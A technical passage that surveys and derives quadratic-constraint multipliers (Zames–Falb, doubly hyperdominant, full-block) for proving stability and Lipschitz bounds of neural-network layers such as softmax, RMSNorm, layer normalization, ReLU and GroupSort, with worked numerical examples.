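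Kharitenko and Scherer prove the stronger result that no stability test is better than the Zames–Falb test for someone who knows only that the nonlinearity is a convex gradient with a given slope range, and who wants a guarantee for every dimension d. They take d identical copies of a scalar linear system G that interact only through a d-dimensional gradient of a convex function. The test gives the same answer for every d, because d copies of a valid certificate for one system are a certificate for all of them. Conversely, if the test for G fails to reach a margin ε, then for some d a convex gradient with the assumed slopes makes the gain of the loop at least 1/√(8ε). When no multiplier works at all, such loops can therefore have arbitrarily large gain.

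One of their examples shows how much the filter can contribute. The system is

```
G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6) / (z² + 1.8z + 0.9).
```

*Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) computes the largest slope that doubly hyperdominant multipliers can certify with a window of a few instants. The limit is 0.2845 with two instants and 1.8315 with six. Suppose n copies of G each supply one logit to a softmax with inverse temperature λ and receive back one output minus 1/n. The slope of this softmax is at most λ/2, so the same certificates prove stability for λ up to 0.57 with two instants and up to 3.66 with six. Lengthening the window from two instants to six thus raises the limit more than sixfold, a gain unavailable with the single-weight multiplier, which has no memory.

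The test is not exact for one scalar copy. For the same G, Kharitenko certifies stability in exact rational numbers at a slope of 2, although no Zames–Falb multiplier works beyond about 1.84. The certificate uses a multiplier with nonzero diagonal blocks, and a numerical search over such multipliers reaches a slope of 2.1466. The exactness theorem does not settle whether these multipliers would also help with a particular vector function like softmax, because the theorem's worst-case gradient need not resemble softmax.

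This view is used routinely elsewhere. Gradient descent and its accelerated variants are linear systems in feedback with the gradient of the function they minimize, and the linear system is the same for every coordinate. Li, Lestas and Nagahara (2025) analyse such algorithms with IQCs in this Kronecker form in *First-Order Projected Algorithms With the Same Linear Convergence Rate Bounds*. In control, *Input-Output Stability of Barrier-Based Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses slope restriction and cyclic monotonicity to analyse a controller that replaces hard constraints with smooth penalties.

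However, nobody appears to have published Zames–Falb filters or doubly hyperdominant multipliers for softmax, layer normalization or RMSNorm. Ataei's survey of attention verifiers, from November 2026, covers linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and randomized smoothing, and mentions no multiplier method. The closest published result is Heath and Wills's theorem, which already covers sparsemax, with slopes in [0, 1]. Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that sets small attention weights to exactly zero. It projects the logits onto the set of probability vectors, and subtracting 1/n turns this into a quadratic program of the kind they treat. Softmax solves the same problem with an entropy term instead of the quadratic one, and the short calculations above show that it satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.

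This approach is weak because it uses so little information about the layer. The multipliers for softmax are also valid for any other gradient with slopes in [0, ½], including those whose outputs are negative or do not sum to one.

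## Second view: build multipliers from identities the layer satisfies exactly

Softmax and the two normalizations are known functions, so a certificate doesn't need to cover every other gradient with the same slopes. The second view starts from facts about the layer itself, turns each into a quadratic constraint, and sums the constraints with free weights.

ReLU shows what there is to gain. Let v be a vector of inputs and w = ReLU(v). Both w and w − v are nonnegative, and in every coordinate one of the two is zero. Therefore

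```
2wᵀQ(w − v) ≥ 0
```

for every matrix Q with nonnegative off-diagonal entries. The diagonal of Q can be anything, because it multiplies products that are zero. If −Q is doubly hyperdominant, this is the familiar constraint for a repeated slope-restricted function, but ReLU does not need the conditions on row and column sums. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, built dynamic multipliers for a single ReLU from this constraint and two similar ones. The resulting stability margins were less conservative than those from Zames–Falb multipliers, "sometimes dramatically so". The 2026 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues extends the method to many ReLUs and proves that the new class contains the old one.

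### GroupSort and Householder activations

The paper by Pauli and colleagues, which treats GroupSort, is the worked precedent for functions that couple their coordinates. GroupSort splits its inputs into groups and sorts each group; with groups of two, it is called MaxMin. An output of GroupSort can change while the input at the same position stays fixed, so LipSDP's diagonal multiplier is invalid for GroupSort, as it is for softmax.

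Sorting preserves the sum of the group and is 1-Lipschitz. Sorting two vectors leaves their lengths unchanged and, by the rearrangement inequality, cannot reduce their inner product, so it cannot increase the distance between them.

For one group, the constraint is

```
[Δx; Δy]ᵀ [ T − 2S     P + S   ] [Δx; Δy]  ≥  0,
          [ P + S     −T − 2P  ]

T = λI + γ11ᵀ,     P = ν11ᵀ,     S = τ11ᵀ,
```

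with λ ≥ 0 and with γ, ν and τ of either sign. To prove it, write a for the sum of the entries of Δx and b for the sum of the entries of Δy. The left-hand side is then

```
λ(‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²) + γ(a² − b²) + 2νb(a − b) + 2τa(b − a).
```

Sum preservation means a = b, so the last three terms vanish. The first term is nonnegative because sorting is 1-Lipschitz.

The Householder activation leaves x unchanged if vᵀx > 0 for a fixed unit vector v, and otherwise reflects it across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. Either way, the part of x perpendicular to v stays the same, and the component along v becomes its absolute value. The same constraint therefore holds with I − vvᵀ in place of 11ᵀ.

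Pauli and colleagues tested the constraint on MaxMin networks that classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Sampled gradients give a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. These are some of the results for Euclidean distances, after adversarial training:

| Network | Lower limit from sampling | New constraint | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.46 |
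| 5 layers, 64 units each | 232.21 | 386.81 | 520.73 |
| 8 layers, 256 units each | 207.08 | 642.07 | 934 |
| 18 layers, 32 units each | 267.32 | 17,432 | 73,405 |

For the smallest network, enumerating all the ways of sorting gives an upper bound of 22.02, and the semidefinite bound is at most about 3% above that. At 18 layers, the semidefinite bound is a quarter of the norm product but still 65 times the sampled value. Rewriting MaxMin as ReLU units gave looser Euclidean bounds on every network where both methods ran.

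In these tests, setting S = P = 0 lost nothing, and it splits the LMI into one small condition per layer. The appendix of the paper states that the simplification never changes the answer for feed-forward networks. A small example contradicts this. Take one input x, four hidden units in two MaxMin pairs, W₀ = (½, ½, −½, −½)ᵀ, W₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and no biases. The two members of each pair are equal, so sorting does nothing, and the output is zero for every x. With S = P = 0, the best certifiable bound is 2, the same as the norm product. Now choose λ = 0, γ = −2, ν = 2 and τ = 0 for both pairs. The constraint's left-hand side becomes −2(a − b)² for each pair. If e₁ and e₂ are the two values of b − a, the change in the output is e₁ + e₂, and the LMI reduces to

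```
(e₁ + e₂)² − 2e₁² − 2e₂²  =  −(e₁ − e₂)²  ≤  0,
```

which holds with ρ = 0. The full constraint therefore proves that the network is constant.

In the paper's own results on residual networks, dropping both S and P raised the bound for a five-layer network with 32 units per layer from 29.75 to 33.04. According to the paper, either matrix alone can be dropped without loss. This is because the three sum terms are combinations of only two products, a(a − b) and b(a − b). The weight γ together with either ν or τ can produce any combination of these, whereas γ alone ties their coefficients together. For any layer with a linear identity, it likewise makes sense to multiply the identity by every available linear expression and leave the coefficients free.

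### Softmax: a fixed output sum

Pauli and colleagues left other nonlinearities to future work, and nobody appears to have published multipliers of this kind for softmax or the normalization layers. The multipliers below are derived here from known properties of the three layers.

Softmax does not preserve the sum of its inputs, but its outputs s always sum to one. Between any two inputs, then, 1ᵀΔs = 0. Add this identity, multiplied by a free linear expression, to the single-weight constraint from Nair's slope range:

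```
2tΔsᵀ(Δx − 2Δs) + 2(1ᵀΔs)(pᵀΔx + qᵀΔs) ≥ 0,
```

with t ≥ 0 and arbitrary vectors p and q. This is an incremental constraint, so it is good for Lipschitz bounds.

The benefit of the sum identity is easiest to see at the output of an attention head. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with fixed scalar values 10 and 11, so that it returns 10s₁ + 11s₂. The weight t alone certifies a Lipschitz bound of 7.43 with respect to the scores, which is half the length of the vector (10, 11). With the sum identity, the bound depends only on the values' deviations from their mean, −0.5 and 0.5, and falls to 0.354, the true Lipschitz constant. When the values are vectors, the identity likewise removes their average.

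The same fact is useful in other kinds of verifier. *STR-Cert* (2024), a method for certifying text-recognition models, points out that earlier linear bounds on softmax treat the outputs separately and ignore their sum. It replaces one output with 1 minus the sum of the others. In an LMI, the same substitution, Δsₙ = −(Δs₁ + … + Δsₙ₋₁), has the same effect as the free vectors p and q and removes a variable.

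Shift invariance, meaning that adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the output, needs no multiplier of its own. Once 1ᵀΔs = 0, the product ΔsᵀΔx is the same for Δx and Δx + c1, so shifts don't affect the single-weight constraint. Shifts can loosen the bound if the sum identity is left out. For example, when all n logits equal the same number x, the output is constant, but the weight t alone certifies only a bound of √n/2. Such shifts occur in real attention heads. In the formula Ataei gives for GPT-2, the key bias adds the same amount to every score of a given query. This amount varies with the query but doesn't affect the attention weights.

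The two properties are equivalent. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) writes the difference between two softmax outputs as Δs = J̄Δx, where J̄ is an average of softmax's Jacobian matrices. J̄ is symmetric, so J̄1 = 0 (adding the same constant to every input leaves the output unchanged) and 1ᵀJ̄ = 0 (output changes sum to zero) are the same equation.

No other linear identity exists. Suppose pᵀΔx + qᵀΔs = 0 for all pairs of inputs. When one output is close to 1, the derivatives are close to zero, so Δx can change while Δs hardly changes, and p must be zero. That leaves qᵀΔs = 0. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) notes that the quadratic form of the derivative matrix vanishes only for multiples of the all-ones vector, so q must be such a multiple. Any further multipliers must therefore come from inequalities.

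### Softmax: outputs in the same order as the logits

A larger logit always gets a larger output. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) gives this in a quantitative form, which Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, trace to the hyperbolic tangent:

```
if xⱼ ≥ xᵢ, then   0 ≤ sⱼ − sᵢ = (sᵢ + sⱼ)·tanh((xⱼ − xᵢ)/2) ≤ ½(xⱼ − xᵢ).
```

The lower limit says that s has the same order as x. By the rearrangement inequality, permuting the entries of one of two vectors in the same order cannot increase their inner product, so sᵀx ≥ sᵀΠx for every permutation matrix Π. Averages of permutation matrices are exactly the doubly stochastic matrices, which have nonnegative entries and row and column sums of one. Hence

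```
sᵀ(I − D)x ≥ 0     for every doubly stochastic D.
```

The upper limit says that ½x − s is also in the order of x, so the same argument gives a constraint with the slope limit built in:

```
sᵀ(I − D)(½x − s) ≥ 0.
```

The nonnegative multiples of I − D are the doubly hyperdominant matrices with zero row and column sums. Earlier work used such matrices as weights to couple repeated copies of a function. Here they couple the coordinates of a single softmax, even though each softmax output depends on every logit. For n logits, they provide (n − 1)² independent weights.

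For the logits (0, 0, u), the first two outputs are equal for every u, but the single weight and the sum identity together still allow s₁ − s₂ to be as large as 0.289u. If D is the permutation that swaps the first two coordinates, the constraint becomes −(s₁ − s₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the two outputs to be equal.

These constraints hold about zero, but not for differences. Replacing s by s − (1/n)1 does not change them, because the rows and columns of I − D sum to zero. When the logits go from (2, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 3), the first logit rises by 1 and the second does not change, but the first output falls by 0.299 and the second by only 0.082. The output changes are therefore not in the same order as the logit changes, and the constraint that swaps the first two coordinates fails, with value (1 − 0)(−0.299 + 0.082) = −0.217. Including the slope limit makes this value more negative.

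In a feedback loop around zero, one can also combine the ordering with the Zames–Falb filter. Permuting the inputs of the log-sum-exp function doesn't change its value, so in Heath and Wills's proof one can compare x(t) with a permuted copy of x(t+τ), and the potentials still cancel when summed over time. Each scalar filter weight h(τ) then becomes h(τ)D(τ), with a separate doubly stochastic matrix D(τ) for each delay. The scalar weights must still be nonnegative and add up to less than one.

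### RMSNorm: one positive scalar for all coordinates

After the gain has moved into the next linear map, the output of RMSNorm is

```
y = κx,        κ = 1/√(‖x‖²/d + ε),
```

where κ is a positive number that depends on x but is the same for every coordinate. The output thus always points in the direction of the input. For a positive semidefinite matrix D and a skew-symmetric matrix G, meaning Gᵀ = −G, this gives

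```
yᵀDx = κxᵀDx ≥ 0,        yᵀGx = κxᵀGx = 0.
```

Since κ lies between 0 and β = 1/√ε, the slope limit can come in as well:

```
2yᵀD(βx − y) + 2yᵀGx ≥ 0,

that is, the multiplier    [    0        βD − G ]
                           [ βD + G       −2D   ].
```

Robust control uses the same two weights, called D and G scalings, for one uncertain real gain that multiplies several signals. The weights may vary with frequency if that gain is constant, but κ changes with the input, so D and G have to be constant matrices here. Together they have d² independent entries, or 589,824 for a layer of width 768.

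A small loop shows the difference from a single weight. Let the layer have two coordinates and ε = 1, so that β = 1, and let the rest of the loop be

```
x₁(k+1) = a·y₂(k),        x₂(k+1) = 0.
```

For every a, the state is zero after two steps. With a single weight and a quadratic energy function, the LMI has a solution only for |a| < 2. With a diagonal D, it has a solution for every a, obtained by putting a large weight on the second coordinate and a heavy penalty on x₂ in the energy function. The single weight fails when |a| ≥ 2 because it also allows maps that turn x₁ into y₂, which RMSNorm cannot do.

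Bounds on the input make the constraint much sharper. If the root mean square of x stays between m and R, then κ lies between κ₁ = 1/√(R² + ε) and κ₂ = 1/√(m² + ε), and

```
(y − κ₁x)ᵀD(κ₂x − y) ≥ 0
```

for every positive semidefinite D. With m = 1 and R = 2, κ varies only by a factor of two. Like the smaller slope range 1/m, this version is unavailable for a loop that settles at x = 0.

None of these matrix weights works for differences, because two inputs generally have different values of κ, and Δy is then not a multiple of Δx. For the earlier pair of inputs, Δx = (0, 4) and Δy = (−0.566, 1.131). If G is the skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), ΔyᵀGΔx should be zero but is −2.26. A positive semidefinite D also fails. If D = uuᵀ with u = (1, 0.25), ΔyᵀDΔx should be nonnegative but is −0.283. Lipschitz bounds for RMSNorm therefore still use the single weight and the exact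 identity with the average root mean square.

The symmetry of RMSNorm also allows a larger class of Zames–Falb filters. The layer's potential depends only on the length of x, so all rotations and reflections leave it unchanged, not only permutations. Averages of rotation and reflection matrices are exactly the matrices with spectral norm at most one. A filter can therefore use a full matrix H(τ) as its weight at each delay if the spectral norms of these weights sum to less than one.

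### Layer normalization: the same scalar after centring

Without its gain and bias, layer normalization is y = κPx, where P subtracts the mean and κ is computed from Px. The same weights D and G apply with Px in place of x. Only their action on mean-zero vectors matters, so there are (d − 1)² independent weights. As before, they are valid only about zero.

Unlike RMSNorm, this layer has a linear identity. Its outputs sum to zero for every input, so 1ᵀΔy = 0 for every pair of inputs. As with softmax, the identity can be multiplied by a linear expression with free coefficients, and it is valid in Lipschitz bounds. It remains useful when the centring has moved into the preceding linear map, because that map only makes the mean of the layer's input zero. The output is a separate unknown in the LMI, and the single-weight constraint does not force its sum to be zero. With the identity, a following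 weight matrix W matters only through WP, so the mean of each row of W has no effect.

The entries of y sum to zero before the learned gain g is applied, but the entries of g ⊙ y generally do not. If no gain is zero, the sum of the entries of g ⊙ y weighted by 1/gᵢ is still zero. This is another reason to move the gain into the next map first.

### Constraints with constant terms

Some of the simplest facts about these layers are not quadratic in the inputs and outputs alone. The output of RMSNorm satisfies ‖y‖² ≤ d, and the softmax outputs satisfy sᵢ ≥ 0 and 1ᵀs = 1. To express such facts, put the number 1 in front of the stacked vector:

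```
[1; x; y]ᵀ [ d   0    0 ] [1; x; y]  =  d − ‖y‖²  ≥  0.
           [ 0   0    0 ]
           [ 0   0   −I ]
```

Linear terms such as 2νᵢsᵢ, with νᵢ ≥ 0, go in the first row and column. All layers can share one leading 1, so the LMI grows by only one row. Pauli and colleagues include such a row in their LMI for inputs whose coordinates may each change by at most one unit, and Ataei's moment matrix also has one.

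The norm bound does not help prove a global Lipschitz bound or convergence to zero. If its weight in the LMI is μ ≥ 0, then at the vector (1, 0, …, 0) every other term vanishes and the LMI reduces to μd ≤ 0, so μ = 0. Intuitively, the norm bound is far from tight for tiny signals, and both claims must cover tiny signals.

Claims about the size of an output are different, because the limit to be proved is itself a constant. Suppose the next linear map has weights W. With weight ‖W‖² on the constraint above, the LMI certifies ‖Wy‖² ≤ d‖W‖² for inputs of any size. The slope limit alone, with ε = 10⁻⁵, would let an input with root mean square 1 produce an output with root mean square 316. For softmax, let r be the largest entry of a vector c. Then

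```
r − cᵀs  =  Σᵢ (r − cᵢ)sᵢ + r(1 − 1ᵀs)  ≥  0,
```

so nonnegativity and the sum together prove that a head with fixed scalar values never returns more than the largest of them. Products of two outputs are nonnegative as well, which allows sᵀQs ≥ 0 for every symmetric Q with nonnegative entries, just as for ReLU.

### Does each new layer need a new proof?

Once someone has checked that a layer is the gradient of a convex function, a whole theory applies to it. With exact identities, someone instead has to find and prove the relevant facts for each new layer. That can go wrong, as it did with the pairwise weights in the original LipSDP.

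This takes less work in practice than it sounds, because the proofs use the layers' properties rather than their formulas. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* states shift invariance, symmetry under permutations and the ordering property for softmax and sparsemax together, with an upper factor of ½ for softmax and 1 for sparsemax. The constraint sᵀ(I − D)(ηx − s) ≥ 0 therefore covers both, with η as that factor. The argument for D and G covers any layer that multiplies its input vector by a bounded positive number, such as the step that normalizes queries and keys in scaled cosine attention, which Nair discusses.

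The same checklist shows when a multiplier does not carry over. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared input by the sum of the squares, also has nonnegative outputs that sum to one. But it is not shift-invariant, and *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) notes that it can fail to preserve the order of the inputs when they are negative and that it is not Lipschitz continuous. The sum identity still holds for this layer, but the ordering weights and the single incremental weight can't be used.

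It is harder to know when the set of constraints is complete. A complete description of all valid quadratic constraints exists for N repeated ReLUs, but it takes 2ᴺ conditions, according to a 2025 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues. For softmax, nobody has shown that the sum, the ordering and the slope range yield every valid quadratic constraint.

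## Third view: search over full-block multipliers

The third view treats every entry of the symmetric matrix M as an unknown and searches over all M whose quadratic constraint holds for the layer. Such an M is called a full-block multiplier. A hand-made list of constraints for softmax may omit the one needed to prove the claim, but this search includes every valid quadratic constraint by definition. No certificate built from quadratic constraints at a single instant can therefore be tighter, and if the search fails, no constraint of that kind would have helped.

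For ReLU, the improvement can be large. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, derived the complete set and showed that only ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v), satisfy all of it. In a feedback loop with four ReLUs, constraints from ReLU's known identities proved stability up to a loop gain of about 0.70, and the complete set proved it up to about 1.10. For a network with three ReLUs, LipSDP's diagonal weights gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and the complete set of incremental constraints gave 1.1817. The lower bound agrees to four decimals with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs.

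This set excludes constraints that link different instants, such as the dynamic ReLU multipliers that Vahedi Noori and colleagues published in 2026. Giving those multipliers a longer memory never worsens the optimal bound.

### The complete set for sector-bounded functions

A scalar function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if φ(v)/v is always between α and β. Take m such functions, one per coordinate and possibly all different. At any input v, the output is w = Γv, where Γ is a diagonal matrix with entries in [α, β]. The constraint with multiplier M is valid for all such functions exactly when

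```
[I; Γ]ᵀ M [I; Γ] ⪰ 0     for every diagonal Γ with entries in [α, β].
```

If the condition holds, multiplying it by v on both sides gives the constraint. If it fails for some Γ and some v, the linear functions φᵢ(v) = Γᵢᵢv lie in the sector and violate the constraint at that v. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for a multiplier to be valid.

Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion Multipliers* that requiring all m functions to be the same does not enlarge the set of multipliers. One can slightly perturb a violating v so that its entries differ, and then a single scalar function can pass through all m points.

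Γ ranges over an m-dimensional cube, and each point of the cube gives one semidefinite condition. A solver cannot handle infinitely many conditions.

### Checking only the corners

Write M in blocks, with Q at the upper left, S at the upper right and R at the lower right. The condition then reads

```
h(Γ) = Q + SΓ + ΓSᵀ + ΓRΓ ⪰ 0.
```

A common relaxation tests only the 2ᵐ corners of the cube, where every entry of Γ is α or β. This test is unsound on its own. For example, for one function in the sector [0, 1], the false constraint w(w − v) ≥ 0 corresponds to h(γ) = γ² − γ, which is zero at both corners but −¼ at γ = ½.

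Requiring R to be negative definite repairs the test, because h is then concave. For any θ between 0 and 1,

```
h(θΓ₁ + (1−θ)Γ₂) − θh(Γ₁) − (1−θ)h(Γ₂)  =  −θ(1−θ)(Γ₁−Γ₂)R(Γ₁−Γ₂)  ⪰  0.
```

Every point of the cube is a weighted average of corners, so h at that point is at least the same weighted average of its corner values. Nonpositive diagonal entries of R are already enough, because h is then concave in each coordinate separately and still takes its minimum over the cube at a corner.

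*Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) calls these "polytopic bounding" multipliers, a name from robust control, where engineers used them for uncertain parameters that vary in a polytope. These multipliers include the diagonal ones as a special case.

### An exact description with finitely many conditions

Biertümpfel and colleagues found a finite description of the whole set using a function with slope α to the left of zero and slope β to the right. Its difference quotient between two inputs on opposite sides of zero can take any value between α and β. When the function is applied to each of m coordinates, its pairs of input and output differences (Δv, Δw) are therefore the same as the input-output pairs of all sector-bounded functions.

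Once the signs of both inputs are fixed, everything is linear in their absolute values. The constraint then requires a quadratic form to be nonnegative for all nonnegative vectors, which means its matrix must be copositive. Each of the two inputs has 2ᵐ sign patterns, so there are 4ᵐ copositivity conditions, each on a 2m × 2m matrix.

Most of these conditions are redundant. Any input and output in the sector can be written as v = E(a + b) and w = E(βa + αb), where E is diagonal with entries ±1 and a and b are nonnegative vectors. So M is valid exactly when

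```
[ E    E  ]ᵀ M [ E    E  ]     is copositive for every E.
[ βE   αE ]    [ βE   αE ]
```

E and −E give the same condition, so 2ᵐ⁻¹ conditions are enough. For m = 2, that is two instead of sixteen.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. The usual substitute is to test whether it is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. This condition is always sufficient for copositivity, and it is also necessary for matrices up to 4 × 4. Biertümpfel and colleagues conclude that their description is exactly computable for m ≤ 4, but their matrices are 2m × 2m, so the theorem covers only m ≤ 2. The limit m ≤ 4 is correct for the earlier ReLU conditions about zero, whose matrices are m × m.

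In the paper's numerical example, the certified bound on the loop's gain is 11.49 with diagonal multipliers, 7.844 with the corner relaxation and 6.050 with the complete set. The second improvement is puzzling because the last two bounds should be equal under the assumptions of the paper's stability theorem. The theorem assumes that the output w of the nonlinearity does not reach its own input within the same time step. In that case, setting the state and the disturbance in the LMI to zero leaves only w. The energy at the next step and the squared output are nonnegative, so wᵀRw must be negative for every nonzero w. Every multiplier that satisfies the LMI therefore has a negative definite R, and if it belongs to the complete set, it also passes the corner test.

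So the value 6.050 comes either from a loop with an instantaneous path, which the theorem excludes, or from an error. The published formula mistakenly has rΓ + cI instead of rI + cΓ, where c is the midpoint of the sector and r is half its width. For negative α, this mistake admits invalid multipliers. The copositive description can still matter when one multiplier covers several layers of a network, as in the three-ReLU example, because one layer's output then feeds the next layer's input instantly.

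### From slopes to Jacobians

In a coupled layer, a full matrix takes the place of the diagonal Γ. As with softmax earlier, the output difference between two inputs is Δy = J̄Δx, where J̄ is the average Jacobian along the line between them. J̄ lies in the convex hull of the Jacobians. An incremental constraint is therefore valid if

```
[I; J]ᵀ M [I; J] ⪰ 0     for every J in the convex hull of the layer's Jacobians.
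```

The techniques used here are old. *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality*, by Açıkmeşe and Corless, uses LMIs to design state estimators for nonlinearities described by a set of incremental multipliers. *On spatially uniform behavior in reaction-diffusion PDE and coupled ODE systems* (2009) encloses a Jacobian in the convex hull of constant matrices, so that finitely many matrix inequalities replace a condition at every state. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) defines incremental multipliers for any vector function but works mainly with elementwise ones.

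The complete set of multipliers about zero is already known for the Householder activation, which couples its inputs and has two linear pieces, the identity and a reflection. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that this set consists of all M that satisfy two semidefinite conditions, one with J = I and one with J = I − 2hhᵀ, where h is the unit vector of the reflection. Neither condition involves copositivity. The same result covers MaxMin on a single pair, for which Pauli and colleagues had built structured multipliers.

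Nobody appears to have published full-block multipliers for softmax or the normalization layers. What follows is a derivation from their Jacobians.

For Lipschitz bounds, the hull condition does not loosen the bound as long as each layer has its own multiplier. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close, so a valid M must satisfy the condition at every Jacobian. The LMI forces R to be negative semidefinite, so concavity extends the condition to all averages of Jacobians. To see why R has this sign, suppose all changes are zero except the output change Δh of one layer. The LMI's quadratic form then reduces to ΔhᵀRΔh, plus ‖WΔh‖² if the layer feeds the network's output, plus uᵀQu for each later layer that receives a change u. The Jacobians of ReLU, softmax and both normalizations can be arbitrarily close to zero, so Q is positive semidefinite for each of them. The terms other than ΔhᵀRΔh are therefore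 nonnegative, and since the LMI requires the sum to be nonpositive, ΔhᵀRΔh must be nonpositive too.

### Softmax: one corner for each pair of logits

The Jacobian of softmax is a sum over pairs of logits. With eᵢ for the i-th unit vector,

```
Diag(s) − ssᵀ  =  Σ_{i<j} sᵢsⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ.
```

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the same identity as a quadratic form, in which sᵢsⱼ multiplies (vᵢ − vⱼ)². The matrices in the sum are constant. Only their weights sᵢsⱼ depend on the input. These weights are nonnegative, and their total is

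```
Σ_{i<j} sᵢsⱼ  =  ½(1 − ‖s‖²)  ≤  (n − 1)/(2n),
```

because ‖s‖² is smallest, at 1/n, when all outputs are equal. Call the limit c. Every Jacobian of softmax then lies in the polytope with these corners:

```
0     and     c·(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ     for every pair i < j.
```

That makes n(n − 1)/2 + 1 corners, or 46 for ten logits, while a cube of ten independent slopes has 1,024. Write d = eᵢ − eⱼ. With R negative semidefinite, M is valid if Q ⪰ 0 and, for every pair,

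```
Q + c(Sddᵀ + ddᵀSᵀ) + c²(dᵀRd)ddᵀ ⪰ 0.
```

For two logits, the polytope is exactly the segment from 0 to ¼ddᵀ, and the softmax Jacobian takes every value on it except 0, which it only approaches. But the problem is then scalar, because the output depends only on x₁ − x₂, and the single weight with the sum identity already gives every useful multiplier. A full-block search can therefore help only with three or more logits.

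However, the polytope is too large there. The vector d has squared length 2, so a corner has slope 2c = 1 − 1/n. For ten logits, the polytope allows a slope of 0.9, but the true limit is ½.

Even so, it can certify a much smaller Lipschitz bound than the single weight. Suppose a network takes one number x, adds x to eight of 16 logits and subtracts it from the other eight. It returns the sum of the softmax outputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and each of the four combinations of input sign and output sign occurs four times. The single weight and the sum identity certify a bound of 4. In the polytope, a pair contributes at most 2 · 2 · c with c = 15/32, so the corner conditions certify any bound above 1.875. (One choice that works is S = 0, R = −aaᵀ and a Q that is very large in the directions perpendicular to b, where b is the vector of input signs and a is the vector of output signs.) The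 derivative of the output is the covariance of two quantities that are always ±1, so the true constant is at most 1, and suitable biases bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

### Tightening the polytope

Softmax cannot put the weight c on a single pair when n is larger than two, since sᵢsⱼ ≤ ¼. A stronger fact holds for all the pairs that share a logit:

```
Σ_{j≠i} sᵢsⱼ  =  sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)  ≤  ¼.
```

*CLOOB* (2021), a paper on training joint models of images and text, uses this row bound to show that the Jacobian's norm is at most ½. The argument uses only the row sums, so it applies to any nonnegative pair weights that satisfy the bound. Adding the n row bounds to the polytope therefore restores the correct slope limit. The corners with weight ¼ on one pair are the limiting case in which Nair found that the slope limit is tight.

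For example, let the three logits be x, −x and 0, plus any biases, and let the network return s₁ + s₂ − 2s₃. The single weight with the sum identity gives a certified bound of 0.866, and the original polytope gives 1. With the row bounds, the certified bound can get arbitrarily close to 0.75, the best constant that holds for all biases.

The new polytope has more corners. For three logits, it has seven instead of four. For ten, it has more than 1,200 instead of 46, because every ordered choice of two disjoint pairs adds a corner. A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the original polytope and add Nair's single-weight multiplier to M. This adds one unknown, and because the sum of two valid multipliers is valid, the result is never worse than with either alone.

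One can also add inequalities selectively. For any two disjoint groups of logits, the weights of all pairs with one member in each group sum to the product of the groups' total outputs, which is at most ¼. The row bound is the case where one group has a single member. In the example with 16 logits, two such inequalities lower the certified bound to essentially 1.

Bounding the logits also helps. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) defines incremental constraints that need to hold only on given input sets, and a set of inputs is often known. If each logit stays in an interval, the closed-form formulas Ataei uses give intervals for the attention weights. If those intervals guarantee that one token receives at least 90% of the attention, then ½(1 − ‖s‖²) is at most ½(1 − 0.81) = 0.095, and the slope at the corners falls to 0.19. The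 line segment between two inputs in a box stays in the box, so the average-Jacobian argument still applies.

### RMSNorm: a sphere of directions

As shown earlier, the Jacobian of RMSNorm's core has eigenvalue 1/r perpendicular to the input x and ε/r³ along it, where r is the regularized root mean square. It therefore almost suppresses changes along u = x/‖x‖. Softmax has finitely many pairs, but here u can be any unit vector, so the suppressed directions form a sphere. Each direction gives the convex hull of the Jacobians its own extreme point, because for a fixed u the linear function tr J − 2d·uᵀJu reaches its maximum over all Jacobians only at inputs parallel to u. The hull therefore has infinitely many extreme points, and any finite list of corners either misses some Jacobians or includes matrices that are not averages of them.

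An exact answer is still possible, without corners. Set ε = 0 and suppose that all inputs have root mean square at least m. For two nearby inputs,

```
Δy = (1/r)(Δx − (uᵀΔx)u),     r ≥ m.
```

As u ranges over all directions, Δy covers the whole sphere whose diameter is the segment from 0 to Δx/r. As r grows from m to infinity, these spheres fill the ball ΔyᵀΔx ≥ m‖Δy‖². This inequality is the single-weight constraint, so the layer produces every pair of differences that the constraint allows, at least in the limit.

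The S-lemma, a theorem about when one quadratic inequality implies another, then shows that every valid incremental multiplier is a nonnegative multiple of the single-weight one plus a positive semidefinite matrix. Adding a positive semidefinite matrix only makes the LMI harder to satisfy, so a full-block search for RMSNorm cannot give a better Lipschitz bound than the single weight. The same holds for layer normalization with at least three coordinates, because the directions of its centred inputs then still form a full circle or sphere.

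With unrestricted inputs and a positive ε, there is a little more to find. Let β = 1/√ε. The part of Δy perpendicular to Δx is at most 0.193β‖Δx‖, while the single weight allows 0.5β‖Δx‖. For every skew-symmetric G with spectral norm at most one, this gives the incremental constraint

```
ΔyᵀGΔx + 0.193β‖Δx‖² ≥ 0.
```

With the usual small ε, though, β is so large that the bound remains loose.

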